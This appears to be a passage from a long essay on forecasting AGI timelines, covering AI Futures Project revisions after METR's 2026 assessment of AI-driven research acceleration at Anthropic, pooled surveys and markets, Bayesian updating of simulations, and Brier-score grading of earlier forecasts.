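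Kokotajlo had a fourth method. The group had found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this. The comparison uses outside evidence, but it starts from a scenario he helped write.

METR's report came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had given a very low probability to AI speeding up research as much as METR's estimate implied. All three methods used that model, so their agreement offered no protection against this. Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the whole group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

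The group then tried a new set of methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
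| Keep only the main model's simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The dates are again fairly close, and again they have a common source. Most of them depend on Anthropic's figures for its own work or on METR's judgement of what it saw at Anthropic. SAR in 2027 is likely if those figures are right, but the table gives little evidence about whether they are. The last row is also fragile, because its dates moved later when the forecasters additionally required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

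### Adjusting the result by hand

Forecasters usually adjust their model's output before publishing it. In December 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for AC, and he moved it to mid-2032. He also moved the date by which AC was 90% likely to have arrived from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were that the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and that a shortage of good training data might slow progress in ways the model didn't represent.

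The reason for doing this is that a model includes only what its makers thought of and could quantify, and Lifland knew of at least one thing it left out. If he believed 2032 but published 2030, he would be giving readers a date he thought was wrong. He had also distrusted the group's previous model in the same way, and in December he thought his later date had been the better one.

The case against adjusting a model's forecast by judgment is that the adjustment can leave the model with no influence on the result. A forecaster who dislikes the model's answer can always find an omitted factor that would change it in the direction they prefer, and nobody can check an adjustment for "unknown mistakes". Such mistakes can also make a forecast too late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* itself guesses that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

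So far, Lifland's adjustments seem to have made his forecasts less accurate. He now expects SAR, a harder milestone than AC, in 2027. If he is right, AC will have arrived by then too, and the unadjusted date of late 2030 will have been closer than mid-2032. The previous model's date of December 2028 will also have been closer than the 2030 he preferred. Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly deferred to the model in December 2025 and moved his forecast later, despite his intuition that AC could not be more than five years away. On present evidence, he would have done better to trust his intuition. None of these dates has been settled yet, and two people's experience with two related models is a very small sample.

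In August 2026, Halstead made a different kind of adjustment because he thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Widening a forecast is usually easier to justify than shifting it, because every model leaves out some uncertainty. But Halstead only moved probability from earlier years to later ones. Someone who thinks the model could be wrong in either direction should add probability to both the early and late years.

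The AI Futures Project publishes the model's output next to the adjusted forecast and gives reasons for the adjustment. This is the best safeguard available, because anyone can later check which was closer. Before adjusting the output for a concern, a forecaster should also check that the concern has not already affected the inputs. If doubts about training data led someone to assume slower growth, moving the final date for the same reason would count the doubts twice.

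### Surveys, panels and markets

The main pooled forecasts now give medians from 2027 to 2116.

| Source | When people answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | Second half of 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a video game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus and Manifold markets combined | By December 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 2030 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | Second half of 2026 | Harder tests, including a robot that assembles a model car | November 2030 |
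| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Differences in definition explain only some of this spread. The expert panel's event excludes physical work, yet its median is two decades later than that of the Metaculus question with the robot. The panel does set a higher bar for mental work. The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who find AGI plausible and interesting are probably over-represented.

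Surveys have their own selection problem. In the 2022 round of the researchers' survey, 738 of the 4,271 people invited (17%) gave forecasts, and Epoch AI suggested that those expecting AGI soon might have been keener to reply. The median forecast was 2059 that year and 2047 a year later. An expert consensus that moves 12 years in one year is not a very stable guide, and the same researchers might not give 2047 today.

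The companies building AI forecast even earlier dates, and Anthropic and OpenAI have named 2027 and 2028. These companies know more about unreleased models than anyone else, but they also have the most to gain if people believe their forecasts.

Markets correct errors by letting people who know better make money, an incentive that works badly for AGI. When the reader of the thread proposed the $78 bet, Kokotajlo answered that if he won, he would either not be around to collect or have much less need for money. To him, the bet offered a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing. Anyone who shares that view has no reason to buy at any price, which leaves the market to people who expect AGI later or expect it to change less. In another bet, Kokotajlo had got around this problem by finding a sponsor to lend him his possible winnings in advance, though he noted that the loan's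 effective interest rate was rather high.

A forecaster should start with the source whose event is closest to the target and adjust its forecast for differences in definition and for its age, rather than average the table's medians. For an agent that can see, talk, reason and act physically, the closest source is the stricter Metaculus question. The expert panel's forecasts are a useful warning that many informed people expect AI to take much longer to become broadly competent at work than to pass a set of tests.

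### AI systems as forecasters

A pool of forecasters can now include AI systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as those in the ForecastBench benchmark and the Metaculus Cup tournament. The strongest are specialised systems from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. This is a large practical change because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

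Conditional questions ask how likely one thing is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the post, the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there expected gradual improvement and thought that top superforecasters were still ahead. This weakness matters for timelines because a route like Perez's consists of conditional questions, such as how likely action is to succeed if language and vision already have.

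If they do improve, cheap AI forecasts could make much more detailed models possible. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No panel of people would estimate a probability for each, but an AI system could, for the price of the computing time. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test how well such forecasts separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.

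AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. The best humans and the best AI systems have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI then solved one.

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that these misses might be ordinary bad luck. Events that forecasters call 5% likely should happen 5% of the time, and because AI's abilities tend to rise together, a long list of misses may be one miss counted many times. This explains a single bad year better than several in a row, because forecasters had the chance to correct themselves after each one. The other explanation is that forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust slightly, and this method fails in a field where scaling trends have been the better guide.

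An AI forecaster does not add the independent judgment that a pool of timeline forecasts needs, because it has learned from much the same published arguments as the human forecasters and has erred in the same direction. Telling it to assume fast progress does not help. Researchers at the institute said that it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from the assumption. Its accuracy on long-range questions is also unknown, because those questions take decades to resolve. For now, a forecaster can reasonably use AI systems to predict short-term inputs, such as next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, while correcting for their tendency to guess too low on AI questions.

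## Updating the forecast and checking its record

Perez's fractions imply four outcomes, each with a 25% chance: the language stage fails, language works but vision fails (3/4 × 1/3), both work but action fails (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2), or all three work, which is the prosaic route. When models complete the language stage, three equally likely outcomes remain, so the chance of the prosaic route rises from 1/4 to 1/3. When models complete the vision stage as well, it rises to 1/2.

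This update needs no new information about action, because Perez had already written down what success at the earlier stages would imply. But the fractions don't reflect how that success happened. If a stage takes half as long as expected, the forecaster has probably learned that scaling works better than expected, and should raise the later fractions too.

### When time passes and AGI does not arrive

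Each year without AGI rules out the part of the forecast that fell in that year. The forecaster removes that probability and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 100%:

chance of arrival by t, given none so far = (F(t) − F(now)) ÷ (1 − F(now))

The earlier reconstruction of Perez's mixture puts 12.3% of the probability before the start of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives by 2037 drops from 37% to 29%, and the median moves from 2054 to 2062. The prosaic route's weight falls from 25% to 20% because a larger share of its probability was on the years before 2027 than in the rest of the mixture.

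Completed stages and elapsed time therefore pull in opposite directions. The table applies both, keeping Perez's original dates for the prosaic route.

| Stages complete by the start of 2027 | Prosaic weight from the stages alone | After removing the elapsed years | AGI by 2037 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 29% | 2062 |
| Language | 33% | 27% | 35% | 2056 |
| Language and vision | 50% | 43% | 49% | 2038 |

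The last row's estimate is too high for anyone who thinks that vision was complete in March 2023, when GPT-4 passed the loosest tests. Perez gave action a median of two more years and a maximum of about six, so on that view the route should probably have finished by March 2025. Nearly three quarters of the probability for when action would be complete falls before the start of 2027. The prosaic weight therefore drops from 50% to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2037 is only 31%.

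A forecaster therefore gains little by counting a stage as complete on an easy test. On the loosest tests for all three stages, the route was complete in June 2026 and AGI should already exist. But no model yet sees and acts as reliably as a person, so those tests were too loose for the event Perez had in mind. The middle row seems the fairest reading, since models can hold an everyday conversation but still misjudge what they see.

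### Filtering simulations

A forecaster can apply Bayes' rule to a forecast built from thousands of simulated futures by discarding the futures that don't match new evidence and counting the rest. Suppose AI advances fast in 100 of 1,000 simulation runs, at a medium pace in 400 and slowly in 500. A new measurement then matches 30 of the fast runs, 20 of the medium ones and one of the slow ones. Of the 51 runs that remain, 30 are fast, so the chance of a fast future has risen from 10% to 59%.

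A hard filter treats the measurement as certain. If the forecaster thinks the measurement has only a 60% chance of being right, the answer should be a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the result from the runs that match and 40% on the result from those that don't. In the example, this gives a 38% chance of a fast future instead of 59%.

Filtering also can't add a future that the model never generated. If the model leaves out a cause of the measured result, some runs may still match that result for the wrong reason, and the forecaster will then extrapolate from the wrong cause.

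### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The most important forecast update of 2026 used a measurement from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team studied whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the team saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, staffing figures and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

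The main public result, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits METR's overall judgement of a doubling on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

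METR's tentative estimate for October 2026 is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Progress also sped up at about the time that Claude became able to write code for hours by itself, which is consistent with AI being the main cause.

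Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could give others "a road map" for going faster.

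A forecaster has to treat the 80% as testimony from a well-placed source. There is some reason to trust that source, METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an auditor inclined to favor Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

### Why a doubling is a large change

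Overall progress depends on more than researchers' work, so AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the speedup in three steps.

1. Effective compute grows through both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the entire acceleration, which means improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (The growth rates used earlier, 0.56 orders of magnitude a year from computing power and 0.48 from algorithms, give 3.2.) Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
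2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff had estimated a factor of up to 12 in informal Slack polls. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

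In August Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Project's simple speedup model to estimate a 21-month wait for an Automated Coder (AC), putting the present uplift at 2 and the uplift needed at 20. If the present uplift were 10 instead, with the same five-month doubling time, the wait would be about five months. The factor of 10 covers all research work, and AI probably speeds up programming by more than the rest.

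### How the AI Futures Project filtered its model

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Progress had risen to roughly 1.9 times its old pace, and they attributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, an effect this large had less than a 4% chance.

The forecasters then kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in these simulations was February 2027. These simulations tend to start with better AI researchers than the forecasters had assumed. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The simulations also include the feedback from further automation, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

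Also requiring runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the dates later because it removed many runs that had been further behind in May and were climbing more steeply. Since adding one data point to the filter shifted the forecast, the forecast needs a wide range.

The group considered its simpler extrapolations and a toy model by Tom Davidson rather than simply adopting February 2027. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in around a year if AI can keep improving itself through software alone. The group concluded that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

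Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations were compatible with the measurement, which suggests that the model may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why. Filtering the simulations also assumes that METR's 80% is correct. If Anthropic was partly recovering from a slow period, the remaining simulations would still attribute the recovery to automation and project it forward.

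### Objections to so large a revision

Toby Ord interprets the test scores differently, and 80,000 Hours considers his interpretation the best pushback so far. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it is speeding up progress 1.3-fold, which should change a forecast much less than a 1.7-fold speedup would.

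The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but accepting it means giving up an argument readers can check and relying on redacted evidence instead.

The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% faster than its pace before October 2025, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. That could be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would also suggest that its earlier pace was unusually slow, or because the rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to reproduce the acceleration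 from public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him.

Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on the kind of work that Naam examined at OpenAI and Google. It could also understate progress. 80,000 Hours points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving famous open problems.

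Zvi puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. His complaint that people updated late has some support, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR reported. Someone who had updated on that estimate would have needed a smaller update in November.

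On balance, a large revision was right, but a forecaster should not give the filtered dates full weight. Mixing filtered and unfiltered runs, as in the example above, would keep some probability on Ord's reading and still put SAR much earlier than the August forecast did.

### Learning or excess sensitivity?

The AI Futures Project has changed both its dates and its milestones since April 2025, so a chart of its headline years would be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had just moved from 2027 to 2028 when the project published the *AI 2027* scenario. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

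| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Not given separately |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2026, the median forecasts for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. By November, the estimated probability that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, which put the medians close to the end of 2027.

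Kokotajlo's dates therefore moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in a row. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how much the group's estimates moved with each new data point, and the April revision suggests that they moved a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their AC medians about 18 months earlier because, they explained, coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. If AC were eight doublings away, that change alone would bring it forward by a year.

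Large swings in a forecast can be reasonable, because a small change in a growth rate can make a large difference to the predicted date. But the swings should not be predictable, since a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today.

There is also a limit to how much forecasts should move in total, which can be measured by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. For a yes-or-no question that starts at probability p, this total should average p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known, if the forecaster's probabilities are right given the evidence. At 30%, this is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 10%, then to 50%, 20% and 60%, already has a total of 0.45. One such sequence could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on most questions is reacting to noise.

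Medians can't be tested this way when the milestones change. With every update, the group would need to publish its probability for the same event, such as SAR by the end of 2027.

So far, the group's revisions look more like slow learning than reactions to noise. If the April revision had been an overreaction to a few good months, the evidence since then should have moved the dates later, but it moved them even earlier. The November revision is harder to defend this way because so much of it rests on one report. If the group moves SAR back to 2029 next spring after a disappointing model or two, the criticism that its forecasts are too sensitive to new evidence will be much more plausible.

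### Scoring a forecast

To calculate a Brier score, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast probability and square the result. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On the loosest tests, all three of Perez's stages succeeded:

| Stage | Perez's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 75% | 0.063 |
| Vision | 67% | 0.111 |
| Action | 50% | 0.250 |
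| Average | | 0.141 |

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 75% likely can expect a score of 0.188 by saying 75%, 0.21 by saying 60% and 0.25 by claiming to be certain it will happen. But three related events are too few to show that Perez is a good forecaster, and the vision stage can't be scored yet under stricter tests.

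A forecast of one arrival date is even harder to test. In the ministry example, the narrow and broad forecasts both have a median of 2040. The narrow one gives 35% to the five years from 2036 to 2040 and the broad one gives 12%, so if AGI arrived in 2038, the result would favour the narrow forecast by about 3 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between them would then be only 74% confident in the narrow one. If AGI arrived in 2033, the result would favour the broad forecast by just 1.4 to 1. Scoring each year separately doesn't help, because a single arrival date determines the outcome for every year. The result would also come too late for the ministry to use.

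Intermediate predictions can be better for telling forecasters apart because there are many of them. If each result favours one forecaster by 1.4 to 1, then 20 independent results favour that forecaster by more than 800 to 1. The real figure will be far lower, because predictions about AI are seldom independent and a single new model can settle a dozen benchmarks at once. Intermediate predictions also test only the part of the forecast that they concern, so someone can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about which score amounts to AGI.

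### Perez's durations

Perez's durations can be scored by where each result fell in its predicted range. The table treats the ranges as 90% intervals, as in the earlier simulation, and uses the loosest tests.

| Stage | Perez's median | Actual time | Percentile of Perez's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.5 years | 2.6 years | 53rd |
| Vision | 4 more years | None | Below the 1st |
| Action | 2 more years | At most 3.3 years | 70th or lower |
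| Whole route | 8.5 years | At most 5.8 years | About the 5th |

Judged by the bar exam, language arrived on schedule, but the hardest of Jones and Bergen's Turing tests would put its arrival at around the 96th percentile of Perez's distribution. The forecast was clearly wrong about vision, which took no extra time. Under Perez's distribution, the chance of that was about 1 in 2,000. The vision test seems to have been far too easy, and Perez also seems to have been wrong to put the stages one after another.

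The forecast as a whole has held up better than its parts. Even on tests that favor the models, the route finished within Perez's range, though only just. On tests that require reliable vision, the route is still unfinished after more than six years, which the range also allows. The forecast held up because its range was wide, and a range that fits both results is weak evidence of Perez's skill.

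### The grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many specific claims about 2025, which the AI Futures Project graded in February 2026. Using evidence up to the end of 2025, the project estimated that the predicted quantities were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places 24 months ahead would take about 37 months.

This result is better than it sounds, because the team deliberately set the scenario near the fast end of its expectations. Astral Codex Ten, whose author was on the team, described it as what an "80th percentile fast scenario" looks like. The team thus thought there was roughly an 80% chance that events would move more slowly, and through 2025 they did. Anyone grading the team's forecasting should compare events with its medians rather than with the scenario.

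The 65% also averages very unequal parts. Second Thoughts points out that uplift, the speed-up AI gives to people's work, was at only 17% of the prediction, while the leading AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction made up much of the rest of the average. An author replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The group explained that its starting figure for uplift was too high because the scenario came out before METR's study of developers. It later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally believed it to be in early 2025.

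The qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The scenario had its leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors found a lead of 0 to 2 months, a clear miss. The prediction that developers would update their models "frequently" is vaguer, and one reader took it to mean every day or week. Another reader asked why the authors had marked predictions about the scenario's first advanced agent as mostly correct when no real system had reached that agent's time horizon.

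By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the turnaround from 17% must be real, but the two figures measure different things. The 17% concerns how much faster people work, while the five-month lead is inferred from benchmark scores and METR's judgement about their cause.

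### A forecast of one benchmark

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made a prediction that is much easier to score. They forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the beginning of 2026.

To reach this figure, they first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading models by release date. Elo is a rating system from chess. Here, a model gains points when people prefer its answer to another model's. They then used an S-shaped curve, which levels off as scores approach 100%, fitted to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings.

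Before using the method, the researchers tested it on 38 models that had already been released. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted scores in the next one.

| Starting from | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of a general-ability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
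| Training computation | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

The figures are typical errors on six other benchmarks. The general-ability factor summarises a model's scores across benchmarks. Release date was a better predictor than training computation in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo over the slightly more accurate general-ability factor because almost every leading model had an Elo rating.

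In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about 6 points too high, well within the error that the backtests suggested. A forecast of no progress beyond the 62.2% that the best public set-up had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 19 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Models did make those gains, but their scores still fell short of the forecast. One likely reason is that the S-shaped curve assumed a perfect score was possible. According to a ChatGPT-written comment under the *AI 2027* grading, OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark for frontier models, partly because some of its tests are faulty. If correct solutions fail those tests, scores will level off below 100%.

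The same paper predicted 54% for agents with a simple set of tools and no special tuning. To score that prediction fairly, somebody would have to test the newer models with the same tools, because most published scores come from more elaborate set-ups. Forecasters can avoid this difficulty by specifying the set-up, benchmark version and date in advance, and by choosing a test on which the best models still have much room to improve.
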